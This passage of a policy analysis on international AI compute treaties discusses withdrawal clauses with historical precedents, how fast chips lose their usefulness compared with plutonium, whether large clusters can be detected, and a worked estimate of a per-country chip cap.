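Finke supports this option partly by citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships. But after a minimum term of about fourteen years, any party could end that treaty for everyone on two years' notice, without giving a reason, and Japan did so. The example is better evidence for a fixed period without withdrawal than for a permanent ban on leaving.

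In 1997 North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN secretary-general replied that it could not do so unless every other party agreed, and the UN still lists it as a party. The legal position is much clearer than under the NPT, where lawyers still argue over dates and reasons, but that has not made North Korea respect the rights in the covenant.

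The same would probably be true of an AI agreement. A state that expelled inspectors would keep its chips, and the other parties would get no formal notice, though the expulsion itself would warn them. They could at least say without dispute that the state was still bound. A great power that objected to being locked in could refuse to join, or it could suspend its participation without calling that withdrawal, as Russia did with New START.

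### Why chips may be easier to control than plutonium

The comparison with North Korea may overstate what a state could keep after leaving an AI agreement, because chips lose their usefulness faster than plutonium does. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the fuel that North Korea unloaded in 1994 still held almost all of its plutonium in 2003. Chips break down, and newer chips soon outperform them.

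Ageing would seriously hinder a state with few chips but barely slow one with many. Suppose, again for illustration, that a quarter of the departing state's remaining chips fail each year and it cannot replace them. A cluster that started with 10,000 chips would never finish the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because the run needs four years of the full cluster's work and the shrinking cluster could deliver only about three and a half, however long it operated. A cluster that started with 100,000 chips would finish in 154 days, compared with 145 if none failed.

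Foreign supply matters more, because most states depend on a few foreign suppliers for advanced chips. Barnett notes that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. Members of the draft treaty would normally sell no chips to outsiders, so a state that left would have only the chips it already held and any it could smuggle in. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world gave up its existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against giving them up because that would also end the safe use of current AI.

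Large clusters are also difficult to hide. A hundred thousand H100s need more than 100 megawatts, over twenty times what the small reactor at Yongbyon was designed to supply. Governments can look for these clusters in satellite images and in records of power use and chip sales. The state could try to spread its chips over many smaller sites and train one model across all of them. Both Barnett and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warn that progress in this technique would weaken any system that monitors only large clusters.

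Knowing where the chips are does not by itself give anyone control over them. In 1994 and 2003 the United States knew where North Korea's fuel rods were, but it feared that an attack might start a war. A data centre might be an easier target, since bombing it would not scatter radioactive material, but the state could still retaliate.

The best use of these weaknesses may be to limit how many chips a country holds at home while it is still a member. One chip in the illustrative cluster performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. If other governments needed a year to agree on a response and carry it out, the most chips a state could hold without being able to finish the run sooner would be:

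(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (365 × 3.456 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 40,000 chips

If better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3, the limit would fall to about 13,000. A medium-sized country could perhaps accept this limit by renting the rest of its computing power abroad. The United States would have to give up nearly all the chips on its territory.
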